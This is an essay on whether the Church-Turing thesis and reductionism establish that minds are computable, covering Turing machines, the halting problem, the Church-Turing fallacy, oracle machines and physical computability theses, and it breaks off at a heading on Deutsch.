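# Can the Church-Turing thesis and scientific reductionism establish that human minds are computable?

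## What it means for a mind to be computable

People who argue that the mind is computable often start from the premises that the brain is a physical system and that everything mental depends on it. They then use the Church-Turing thesis to conclude that a computer can do whatever a mind does.

The Church-Turing thesis comes from mathematical logic, where the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing independently proposed it in 1936 as a claim about what people can calculate by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" approached the mind-body problem through the concept of computability he had introduced in 1936. The argument also relies on reductionism, here the view that minds are nothing over and above physical processes. Whether the thesis and reductionism together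 establish that minds are computable depends a good deal on what "computable" means, and people who call the mind computable can mean at least four things.

### Calculating by rote

Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person employed to do arithmetic by hand, following fixed procedures. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a person can carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication qualifies. So does the truth-table test, which checks whether a formula of elementary logic is true whether its parts are true or false. For a formula with many parts, the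 test would take too long for anyone to finish, but it still qualifies because the definition ignores limits on a person's patience, lifespan and paper.

The condition about insight is the vague one. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, approached it by asking what a clerk at work on a calculation actually does. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, was the search for an effective method to decide whether any given formula of logic is provable. Turing and Church both concluded that no such method exists.)

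Turing's clerk writes symbols on paper divided into squares. The number of different symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting the digits. When the clerk looks elsewhere, the new squares lie within a fixed distance of the old ones, and each elementary step changes at most one symbol. The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind". Turing took the number of relevant states to be finite for the same reason as the number of symbols.

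Turing showed how to avoid the term "state of mind", which a reader might find out of place in mathematics. A clerk could do one step at a sitting, then go away and forget all about it, and still finish the job if he left himself a note each time with instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note is just a string of symbols, and it does everything that the state of mind did.

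### Turing machines

A Turing machine is this clerk reduced to the essentials. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of state and scanned symbol and fixes what the machine prints, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. Church named the device in a review of Turing's paper, as De Mol notes in *Turing Machines* (2018).

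Turing began with a machine that prints 0 1 0 1 and so on forever. It prints only on every other square because more complicated machines need the squares between for rough notes.

| State | Scanned symbol | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on an empty tape. It prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. The tape now holds 0, blank, 1, blank, and the machine is on a new blank square, so it repeats the cycle.

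This machine only scans blanks, so nothing on the tape influences it. Turing also gave a one-state version that does depend on the tape and allows several moves in one rule. On a blank it prints 0. On a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. The last digit printed determines what this version does next, as the current state does in the four-state machine. Turing used the same substitution of written symbols for states in his account of the clerk, who can always avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more down.

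To calculate a function with such a machine, one writes the input on the tape and lets the machine run. It halts when no rule applies, leaving the result on the tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives its value for every input. Squaring a number and finding the *n*th digit of π are both computable.

A rule table is a finite piece of text, so one machine's table can serve as another machine's input. Turing encoded his tables as numbers. In his code the first row of the table above becomes 3133253117: 31 for state 1, 3 for a blank, 32 for printing 0, 5 for a move to the right, 311 for state 2, and 7 to close the rule. The number for the whole machine has 47 digits. Turing then described a universal machine, which has one fixed table and can imitate any other machine. It takes the other machine's coded table as input and, at each step, finds the rule that applies and updates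 a copy of that machine's tape. A modern computer likewise keeps a program in memory alongside its data, which is why people can use "a computer could do it" and "a Turing machine could do it" interchangeably if they ignore limits on time and memory.

### A function that no machine computes

Most functions on the whole numbers are not computable. Every Turing machine has its own code number, so there are no more machines than whole numbers, but there are more functions than whole numbers. The usual example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts or runs for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though people commonly credit it to Turing, whose 1936 proof dealt with the related question of whether a machine goes on printing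 digits for ever.

Bédard (2025) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. All Turing machines can be listed in order of their codes as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Suppose a machine H could take any two numbers *i* and *j* and correctly report whether T*ᵢ* halts on input *j*. One could then use H to build a machine D that works as follows.

- Given a number *i*, D uses H to find out whether T*ᵢ* halts on input *i*.
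- If T*ᵢ* halts on *i*, D goes into an endless loop.
- If T*ᵢ* does not halt on *i*, D prints 0 and halts.

D is a Turing machine, so it is on the list at some place *d*. By construction, D halts on input *d* exactly when T*d* does not. But T*d* is D, so D halts on *d* exactly when it does not halt on *d*. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The result rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it halts. People can still settle many particular cases. If a program halts, anyone can find this out by running it, and a programmer can often prove that a given loop never ends. But a person who could give the right answer for every program would have one kind of mind that is not computable, because no Turing machine can do this.

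### The thesis and the evidence for it

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that an effective method can calculate. The converse is easy to show, since a person can work through a machine's rule table with pencil and paper. Church's version, which appeared a few months before Turing's, used other mathematical notions instead of machines. The logician Kurt Gödel called Church's first proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but Turing's paper changed his mind, and he later described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt".

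Turing's argument about the clerk presumably persuaded him. If Turing's description of the clerk is right, a machine that scans as many squares as the clerk sees, and jumps as far as the clerk's eye can, will duplicate the clerk's work. An ordinary Turing machine can duplicate that machine by taking several small steps for each large one. On this description, the clerk has finitely many states of mind, uses finitely many symbols and has a limited view, so a finite list could cover what the clerk does in every possible situation, however rich those states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this inference as close to a theorem, but whether the description is right remains open.

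Gödel raised a doubt about Turing's description of a clerk in 1972. He objected that the mind in use is always developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This deserves attention as a remark about minds, but it looks weaker as an objection to the thesis, because a clerk whose method developed along the way would no longer be following a finite list of instructions fixed at the start. Turing's student Robin Gandy made the more technical objection that Turing moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Bédard counts the description as physics, a conjecture about how one particular physical system, a working mathematician, behaves. One could equally take it as an account of what the word "effective" means, in which case facts about human eyesight and memory are irrelevant.

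The agreement among independent definitions of computability also supports the Church-Turing thesis. Church gave two definitions, one based on repeated substitution in formulas (the lambda calculus) and one based on defining a function's values step by step from simpler ones (recursion). Later definitions used Emil Post's systems for rewriting strings and idealised computers with numbered registers. Mathematicians have proved that all of these definitions pick out exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Bédard extends the list to the programming language Python, Conway's Game of Life and the video game *Minecraft*. The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed by arguments of this kind and asked what rules out a systematic error common to all the definitions. Such an error can't strictly be ruled out, but it would be surprising because the definitions start from such different places.

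Finally, every effectively calculable function that anyone has checked has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine, and every known way of building new effective methods from old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. There is some reason for caution, because a narrower class introduced in 1923, the primitive recursive functions, might at first have seemed to cover everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it. But that exception was found within five years, and in the ninety years since Church and Turing identified their class, nobody has found a calculable function outside it.

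Turing thought that all arguments for his thesis ultimately rested on intuition. Some later logicians disagree. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich in 2008, and Saul Kripke in 2013, offered what they regarded as proofs, although each rests on assumptions about calculation that a sceptic could question. As a claim about calculation by rote, the thesis is about as secure as a claim can be without being a theorem. But this evidence only concerns people who follow instructions. What is usually called the physical Church-Turing thesis is a separate and stronger claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls inferring that minds are computable from the original thesis alone the "Church-Turing fallacy".

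### Reductionism and supervenience

The standard technical way to say that everything mental depends on the brain is that mental facts supervene on physical facts, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If supervenience holds, two people who were physically identical, particle for particle, in physically identical surroundings would have the same thoughts and feelings. The converse need not hold, since two brains might differ by a few atoms with no difference in thought.

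Supervenience is weaker than reductionism. Someone who believes in non-physical minds could still hold that laws of nature tie each state of mind to a state of the brain, so that the two never vary separately. A reductionist holds that the mind is itself a physical process, so there is no separate thing for such laws to tie to the brain.

Explanatory reductionism is the even stronger view that one could derive mental descriptions from physical ones, so that a good enough reasoner who knew all the physics of a brain could work out that its owner was homesick. A reductionist need not believe this. A rise in the price of bread consists entirely of what people do with bread and money, and those people are made of atoms, but no economist expects to derive the price from equations about atoms.

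The halting problem provides a cleaner case. Whether a program halts on a given input depends entirely on the program and the input, so halting supervenes on them, and it is nothing over and above the steps the machine takes. Yet no effective method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Complete dependence therefore does not guarantee computability. This mathematical example gives no reason to think that anything similar happens in a brain, but it shows that the common argument needs a further premise about *how* the mental depends on the physical, in addition to the claim that it does.

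### Four readings of the claim

Suppose someone asks a woman for the capital of Australia. She pauses, answers "Sydney", and then says "No, Canberra." What would it take for her mind to be computable?

On the *output reading*, her mind is computable if some computable function maps her history of inputs, everything that has reached her senses up to and including the question, to her response. If chance plays a part in what brains do, the function would instead give the probability of each response, perhaps seven in ten for an immediate "Canberra" and two in ten for the slip she made. A program that computes this function has to match her brain's answers, or their probabilities, but it can do so by any method.

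The *simulation reading* is stricter. It requires a computer to reproduce the dynamics of her brain to any desired accuracy, including the electrical and chemical activity during the pause before she answers. A computer that did this, with a model of her ears and vocal muscles attached, would also produce her answers, or at least their probabilities in cases where a tiny error could change the answer. But a program can match her answers without matching anything that happens in her head.

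The *explanatory reading*, also called computationalism, is about the further question of why she said "Sydney" first. Perhaps her brain stores a strong link between Australia and its most famous city, retrieves that link first, checks it against a second record and then overrides it. If the right explanation of her slip involves stored items and operations on them, then she reached "Canberra" by computing. This is a psychological claim, and it could be true of how people remember capitals but false of how they fall into a bad mood.

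On the *sufficiency reading*, any system that ran the right computation would have a mind, whatever it was made of. A machine that ran the same computation as the woman would understand the question about Australia, and would presumably be embarrassed by the slip about Sydney. Someone could accept a computational explanation of her slip and still doubt that running the computation is enough for understanding.

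The simulation reading does not imply the explanatory one, because a computer might reproduce everything the brain does even if the brain is not a kind of computer. Weather forecasting illustrates the difference. Forecasters' programs divide the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculate how pressure, temperature, wind and moisture change in each over successive short intervals. Even if such a program could simulate a thunderstorm to any desired accuracy, the storm would still happen because warm, moist air rises and cools, and because its water vapour gives off heat as it condenses. Nothing in the air looks up a rule or stores a value; that happens in the forecasters' computer. The simulation may help a meteorologist find the explanation of the storm, but that explanation is about air and water.

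Computation helps explain what a pocket calculator does, though not what a storm does. When someone presses 7, + and 5 and the display shows 12, an engineer could trace every current in the circuit without mentioning arithmetic. But to explain why the display shows the sum of whichever two numbers someone enters, the engineer has to mention that some states of the circuit stand for numbers and that the circuit adds them. A computer could simulate the calculator and the storm equally well, so the possibility of simulation can't account for this difference. Computationalists think that the brain resembles the calculator in this respect. They may be right, but the support for their view has to come from how people remember, reason and make mistakes, as the woman did about Sydney, and not merely from the fact that a computer could simulate her brain.

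## What the Church-Turing thesis does and does not say about minds

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland argues that the Church-Turing thesis on its own has no bearing on what a brain can do, because it concerns only what a clerk can calculate with pencil and paper. Piccinini (2007) takes the same view in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*. Someone who accepts the thesis can still believe that the brain works like a Turing machine, that it is a more powerful kind of machine, or that it does not compute at all.

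### The Church-Turing fallacy

The common argument, with the step it leaves out, goes like this:

1. Whatever an effective method can calculate, a Turing machine can calculate. (This is the Church-Turing thesis.)
2. The mind is nothing over and above physical processes in the brain. (This is reductionism.)
3. *Missing premise:* an effective method could calculate a person's responses from the inputs to that person's brain.
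4. Therefore a Turing machine could calculate a person's responses from the inputs to that person's brain.

People who commit the fallacy skip the third line and go straight from the first two to the fourth. Including the third line makes the argument valid, and it then establishes the output reading. But the third line is nearly everything they set out to show. The evidence for the Church-Turing thesis does not support that line, because the evidence is about calculation by rote. Reductionism does not support it either, because one thing can depend completely on another without being computable from it, as the halting problem shows.

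Copeland found the mistake in the work of many well-known authors. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that, according to Turing's results, a standard computer with enough time and memory "can display any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". But a creature that nodded at every program that would halt, and shook its head at every other, would respond systematically, and no standard computer could reproduce its responses. The fallacy is not limited to people who think the brain is a computer. John Searle, a leading critic of the idea that running a program is enough for having a mind, made a similar mistake in 1992 when he thought it followed trivially from "Church's thesis" that a computer could simulate the brain's operations.

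The AI pioneer Allen Newell made a subtler mistake. He took the agreement among the definitions of Church, Turing, Post and others as evidence about the limits of machines in general. Since they were all trying to define effective methods, their agreement is good evidence that they defined those correctly, but it doesn't show whether some machine could do something that no effective method can.

Piccinini suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann provided perhaps the earliest example, in 1951. He drew on Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 description of networks of idealised neurons that, when given a tape, compute exactly what Turing machines compute. Von Neumann concluded that a suitable network could realise "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". The phrase "put into words" is ambiguous. If it means giving an effective method for a behaviour, von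 Neumann was right, but he had not shown that there is such a method for human behaviour. He was wrong if it only means describing the behaviour clearly, since a single sentence describes the nodding creature completely and no such network could do what it does.

Piccinini later found the fallacy in his own entry on artificial intelligence, published in Routledge's 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science. The entry said that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can reproduce mental processes. According to his blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, his manuscript had included a second condition, that McCulloch and Pitts were right to think that mental processes are computations. Someone cut this premise after he submitted the text, presumably without noticing that the sentence now made a different claim, and he never saw proofs.

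Copeland's complaint is often about the claim that a computer could *simulate* the brain. In another post, *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini applies that name to the inference to computationalism, the view that computation *explains* the mind. Computationalism is even further from anything Church or Turing wrote, because a successful simulation would not establish it.

### Three attempts to supply the premise

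Piccinini examines three arguments that try to supply the missing premise or do without it. They aim to show that the functions from neural inputs to neural outputs are Turing-computable. This claim is close to the output reading, except that the inputs and outputs are nerve signals instead of questions and answers.

The first argument replaces the Church-Turing thesis with a thesis about physical systems. Brains are physical systems, so a strong enough thesis of this kind would cover them. Piccinini distinguishes two such theses that people have conflated. According to the *modest* physical thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a computing device computes. According to the *bold* physical thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function whose values any physical system generates, by computation or otherwise. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a version of the bold thesis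 in 1985.

The modest thesis is false if a hypercomputer is physically possible, and nobody knows whether one is. Piccinini finds the thesis plausible for anything the size of a brain, because designs for hypercomputers rely on exotic resources, such as unusual spacetimes, that neurons are unlikely to have. But the thesis implies only that if the brain is a computing device, it is not a hypercomputer. Whether the brain computes has to be established in some other way.

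The bold thesis does imply that the brain's functions are Turing-computable. Piccinini objects that the thesis is false, or at least that nobody has found a true version with this implication. One problem is that no Turing machine can reliably reproduce the outcomes of a genuinely random process. I think this is the weaker of his points, because when chance is involved, the output reading requires only the probability of each response.

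The other problem is that physicists usually describe the world with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage, whereas a Turing machine works on strings of symbols. One can extend the definition of computing to cover continuous quantities, but the extensions Piccinini considers are far too broad. One of them lets a machine use the exact value of a constant with infinitely many digits. Those digits could encode the answer to every instance of the halting problem, and the machine could look the answers up, so the bold thesis is plainly false on that definition.

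Many people who appeal to a physical thesis mean only that a Turing machine can *approximate* any physical process as closely as one likes. Piccinini treats this as a separate question, whose answer depends on the physics and on how close the approximation must be. If any approximation will do, however bad, the claim is trivially true. Under a stricter standard, chaotic systems are a difficulty, because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the computed behaviour no longer resembles the real behaviour.

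Piccinini adds that even if the bold thesis were true, it would be a "Pyrrhic victory" for computationalists. They wanted computation to distinguish thinking from other processes, but the bold thesis would make digestion Turing-computable too. This is a good objection to using the thesis to support the explanatory reading. It does not affect the output reading, which concerns only whether a computer could match a person's answers.

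The second argument tries to show directly that mental processes consist in following an effective method. Its most explicit version is due to the philosopher Judson Webb, who in 1980 listed conditions under which a human being would be no more powerful than a Turing machine:

- A person has only finitely many internal states.
- A person can tell apart only finitely many states of the environment.
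- The person's present state and the state of the environment determine the person's next state.
- They also determine what the person does, out of a finite stock of basic actions.

These closely resemble Turing's assumptions about the clerk, and Webb cited Turing in support of the first two. But Turing's reason for those two, that the clerk would otherwise confuse similar symbols or states, only applies to people who are following a method. His argument doesn't limit the number of states a person can be in while listening to music or falling into a bad mood. Neuroscientists often describe neurons with continuous quantities, which allow for infinitely many states. Webb may still be right that the number is finite, but he would need evidence from physics or biology, and Piccinini finds that he offered none.

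Turing did not think he had described the whole mind. In 1948 he called the ability to follow a method "discipline", and wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called the rest initiative, and he proposed to discover what it consists of in people and then try to copy it in machines. He was hopeful about that, but he did not claim that his 1936 work had proved it possible.

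The third argument, which I find the most interesting, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a psychologist explains how people recognise faces by saying that a part of the brain looks at the incoming image and works out whose face it is. This explains nothing, because that part has to do exactly what the psychologist wanted to explain. Philosophers call such a part a homunculus, or little man. A good theory may begin with intelligent parts if it then breaks them down into less intelligent ones, until it reaches parts that need no intelligence. Dennett argued in 1978 that tasks requiring no intelligence are the ones "any fool can do", and that these are exactly the tasks the Church-Turing thesis covers. On his view, any psychology that does not beg the question will therefore be computable.

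Piccinini accepts this for theories on which the brain follows procedures. If a psychologist says that people carry out a procedure but can't explain how they could do so without insight, the theory contains a homunculus. But a theory can avoid homunculi without mentioning procedures. A physiologist explains digestion by describing what the parts of the stomach do and how they are arranged. No part of the stomach is intelligent or carries out instructions. Explanations in psychology might turn out to be like this. Dennett has shown that the smallest parts of a mind must be unintelligent, but it doesn't follow that they carry out instructions.

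### Oracle machines

If a mind is neither a Turing machine nor magical, one of Copeland's suggestions is that it might be a new kind of machine that Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis. Turing called it an O-machine, and others call it an oracle machine. Copeland's *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* uses it to criticise several popular positions about the mind.

An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one additional basic operation. At certain steps it can put a question to a black box, the oracle, which returns the correct answer. The machine then carries on according to its table of rules. If the oracle answers questions about halting, the machine writes down the code for a program and an input, consults the oracle, and gets back 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not. An oracle machine can therefore do what the impossible machine H was supposed to do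 in the proof about the halting problem. There is no contradiction this time, because the machine D that one builds from H now contains an oracle too, so it does not appear on the list of ordinary Turing machines. (Oracle machines have a halting problem of their own, which the same oracle cannot solve.)

Turing did not explain how an oracle might work, and Copeland does not claim to have found one in the brain. He argues that there are more possible views of minds and computers than the three the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had identified: the brain is a computer, the brain is not a computer but a computer could simulate it, or no computer could even simulate it. Johnson-Laird thought that anyone who rejected all three would have to give up on explaining the mind scientifically. Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation* adds two more. The brain might be a computing machine that,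 like an oracle machine, no Turing machine can match. Or it might not compute at all, and only a machine of that more powerful kind could simulate it.

Copeland also describes a machine that doesn't use an oracle. It receives two electric charges that represent two numbers, reverses the sign of one, adds them, and prints 1 if the total is exactly zero and 0 otherwise, which tests whether the numbers are equal. A Turing machine cannot do this for every pair of computable numbers, even if it has a program for producing the digits of each. It can compare the digits one by one and will eventually find any difference, but if the numbers are equal, it may never be able to stop and print 1. Copeland's machine is an idealisation that requires continuous charge and infinitely precise measurement. A real device or neuron would have to make the same comparison despite noise.

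This shows that even if the brain is a machine, it does not follow that the brain is no more powerful than a Turing machine. But it gives no reason to think that the brain is more powerful, and as far as I can see Copeland does not claim otherwise. He leaves open whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate.

### Does the thesis cover machines after all?

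In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) rejects Copeland's view that the thesis covers only procedures carried out by people. He defends the traditional interpretation, on which the thesis covers any procedure that follows a finite set of rules step by step, whether a person or a machine carries it out. He suspects that Copeland restricts the thesis to people mainly so that hypercomputers will not refute it.

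Part of this dispute is about history. Müller points out that Turing defined a computable number in 1936 as one whose decimal "can be written down by a machine", and that in a 1947 lecture he treated "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes as the same thing. In reply, Copeland notes that a few pages earlier in the lecture, Turing had explained that by a machine process he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out. I think Copeland is right about the lecture.

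Müller also argues that a step-by-step machine could not compute more than a Turing machine anyway. Copeland's favourite counterexample is an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two seconds. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on an answer square, then runs the program and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds, the square contains the answer.

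Müller imagines such a machine computing the digits of π and writing each one over the previous one on a single square. The digit left at the end would have to be the last digit of π, but π has no last digit. So, he argues, either the description of the machine leaves its final state open, in which case it has no output, or the description fixes the final state and leads to a contradiction.

This seems to me less decisive than Müller thinks. One could stipulate that a square keeps its symbol once the machine has stopped changing it. This rule fixes the final state of the answer square, which changes at most once. It leaves the final state of the π square open, because the machine never stops changing it, but that involves no contradiction. Müller considers and rejects several ways of permitting the first machine while excluding the second, but not this one. Whether anything in nature could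 behave like either machine is a separate question.

The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for the argument about minds. Müller himself limits the thesis to procedures made up of discrete steps. He thinks there is good reason to believe that analogue mechanisms, which work with continuous quantities, could compute functions that Turing machines cannot. So even if the thesis covers machines, one still has to show that the brain works by discrete steps according to finite rules before applying the thesis to it. The argument lacks a premise on either reading of the thesis, though the premise differs slightly between them.

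### Interactive computation

Other critics think the thesis covers even less than people suppose. In *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, an unpublished preprint that builds on earlier work by Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner, Petters and Jung (2024) observe that a Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, works undisturbed, and delivers a single result. Early computers processed batches of punched cards in much this way. An operating system, by contrast, runs indefinitely without producing a final answer, and what it does next depends on what its users have done in the meantime. People are more like operating systems in this respect. In a conversation, for example, each person reacts to remarks that are partly reactions to their own.

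Petters and Jung claim that interactive systems have more "expressive power" than Turing machines, meaning that one can use them to represent more kinds of process, including processes that run in parallel or depend on a clock. They do not believe in hypercomputers, and they accept that interactive systems compute the same functions on whole numbers as Turing machines do. They compare the Church-Turing thesis to a rule that all bricks are equivalent for building purposes, which might be true without making all houses equivalent.

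This is a fair warning against using a Turing machine as a model of how thinking works. It is a much weaker objection to the output reading, which concerns a person's whole history of inputs up to the moment of each response. If the woman who said "Sydney" and then "No, Canberra" corrected herself because the questioner raised an eyebrow, the raised eyebrow is part of her history by the time she says "Canberra". A function from histories to responses can take both the eyebrow and its exact timing into account. Whether that function is computable is still an open question, but interaction alone gives no reason to think it isn't.

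### Three claims in place of one

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, agree that the original thesis cannot support the conclusion that people draw from it. The fourteen authors, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss it in connection with *computational functionalism*, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is the computational role it plays. They think that the Church-Turing thesis is probably part of the reason why this view is so popular among computer scientists. In their opinion, it really rests on several claims, each of which one could dispute separately:

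- *Computability in principle*: a Turing machine could simulate the relevant dynamics of the brain.
- *Tractability*: hardware that people could physically build could run the simulation.
- *Functional preservation*: the simulation would keep whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

The first claim is the simulation reading, limited to the aspects of the brain that matter for the mind. It needs a physical thesis that holds at least for brains. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for instance if a faithful simulation needed more memory than anyone could ever build. That limit would matter for engineering, but it is less clear that it matters for philosophy, because if a computer running the right program would have a mind, this remains true even if nobody can build the computer.

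The third claim introduces the sufficiency reading, and the word "whatever" could cover many things. A chip might correctly calculate every voltage in a brain even though its parts interact quite differently from neurons. A computational functionalist would say that the mind depends on the abstract pattern of the computation, so the chip need not leave out anything important. Other theorists think that mental states depend on the physical pattern of causes and effects, or on the regulation of a living body. On those views, a perfectly accurate simulation could leave out the mind.

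## The argument that physics makes the brain computable

Someone who wants to show that minds are computable can leave the clerk out of it and start from physics. The best version of this argument puts the physical Church-Turing thesis in place of the original one:

1. A person's mental states supervene on the person's brain and its surroundings.
2. The brain and its surroundings are physical, and everything that happens in them is a physical process.
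3. A Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. (This is the physical Church-Turing thesis.)
4. Therefore a Turing machine can simulate a person's brain and surroundings to any desired accuracy. (This is the simulation reading.)
5. The simulation includes the person's responses, so a Turing machine can also calculate those responses, or their probabilities, from the person's history of inputs. (This is the output reading.)

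Premises 2 and 3 alone imply the simulation reading. Premise 1 extends the result to the mind, since without it a simulation could get all the physics right and still leave open what the person was thinking.

Premise 1 includes the surroundings because many people doubt that the brain alone is enough. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by what they take experience to depend on, from abstract computation to the whole organism together with its environment. The argument is compatible with any of these views. If the woman's thought about Canberra depends on her body, or on her having once lived there, the simulation has to include her body or the city too. That would make the simulation much bigger, but the argument only claims that it is possible in principle.

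Someone can accept all five lines of the argument and still reject the explanatory and sufficiency readings, because none of the premises is about what explains thinking or what is sufficient for having a mind.

Among people who think that minds are physical, premise 3 is the controversial one. It requires more than cause and effect. *Computation and the Brain* argues that because brains seem to work by cause and effect, they appear to be formally equivalent to a Turing machine. But an oracle in nature could also work by cause and effect. A participant in an online discussion of *The Unexplained Intellect* identifies the extra assumption that the argument needs, which is that the laws of nature have no oracles built into them.

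### How much the argument has to assume

*Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, states the bold physical thesis in almost the same terms as premise 3, but limits it to finite systems. Copeland and Shagrir accept that Piccinini's objection about continuous quantities defeats a thesis about exact computation. Their thesis answers the objection by requiring only simulation to any specified accuracy. For example, a machine can add two numbers with infinitely many digits to within a thousandth by using just the first few digits of each.

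They also describe a "super-bold" thesis, that a Turing machine could answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about all future time. Even if a computer can predict where the planets will be on any given date, as accurately as anyone likes, it doesn't follow that a program can decide whether the solar system will remain stable for ever. Similarly, a universal machine can run any program step by step, but the halting problem is uncomputable. The argument about minds doesn't need the super-bold thesis, because people die, so questions about what someone will do cover only a finite time.

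Copeland and Shagrir regard all these theses as open empirical hypotheses. The usual reasons for believing premise 3 come from three works of the 1980s, by Gandy, Stephen Wolfram and Deutsch.

### Gandy's theorem

In 1980 Gandy set out to analyse what machines can compute, as Turing had done for a human clerk. The clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine may have any number of parts working at once. According to Sieg and Byrnes's *An abstract model for parallel computations* (1999), Gandy was guided by Conway's Game of Life, which is played on an unlimited grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At each step all the cells update together, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the game starts with finitely many live cells, a Turing machine can reproduce it by writing down the next state of each relevant cell in turn, then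 repeating the process on the new pattern.

Gandy generalised this into four principles, which Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, summarise informally:

- *Form of description*: one can describe the device by a set of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next.
- *Limitation of hierarchy*: parts may contain smaller parts, and so on, but there is a fixed limit to how complex this nesting can be.
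- *Unique reassembly*: one can assemble each state from basic parts of limited size, which come in a limited number of types.
- *Local causation*: what happens to each part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood.

The last principle rests on the physical assumptions that the device's parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. Together, these assumptions limit how many parts can affect any given part in a single step.

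Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device satisfying the four principles can compute. To apply this theorem, he needed a further claim, Thesis P, that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles. Nobody has proved Thesis P, and Gandy himself pointed out that it fails in Newtonian physics. Newton's laws allow rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, so an influence can travel any distance in one step. Copeland and Shagrir think it is an open question whether the real world permits devices that violate the principles.

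Thesis P is hard to apply to a brain. Gandy excluded analogue devices, which he counted as "physical" but not "mechanical", and devices that involve chance. The voltages and chemical concentrations in neurons are usually described as varying continuously. Gandy's theorem might still cover the brain if the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse was right that the universe is a computer, a hypothesis that Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak discuss alongside Gandy's. Otherwise the theorem covers only discrete models of the brain, and someone has to show separately that such a model can match the brain.

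Gandy returned to analogue machines in an unpublished 1993 manuscript. Suppose someone proposes an analogue machine to determine which of the first thousand programs halt. Anyone who knew how many steps the longest-running program that halts takes could find the answer with an ordinary computer, by running all thousand programs for that many steps. Any program still running would never halt. Gandy claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine to answer all thousand questions correctly without already knowing that number of steps, or a larger number. He doubted that anyone could prove this in general, and offered it as a challenge.

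### Wolfram's conditions

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, wrote that "one expects" universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system. He said they could do so if information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate, and if space has a finite number of dimensions.

If information has a finite density, a finite description can capture everything about a cubic millimetre of brain. If it travels at a finite rate, only a limited region around that cubic millimetre can affect it during the next millisecond. The number of dimensions matters because even a small region could have infinitely many neighbours if space had infinitely many dimensions. But Wolfram did not prove that nature meets these conditions, so his claim is a conjecture.

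Most of Wolfram's paper is instead about whether there are shortcuts for predicting what a system will do. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without following the moon through every minute. Wolfram suspected that such shortcuts are rare, and that for many systems no method is much more efficient than simulating every step. If brains are like this, premise 3 could be true of them even though no simple formula gives a person's answer. A computer might have to work through everything that happens in the woman's head to find out that she will say "Sydney" and then correct herself.

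### Deutsch's principle and quantum computers

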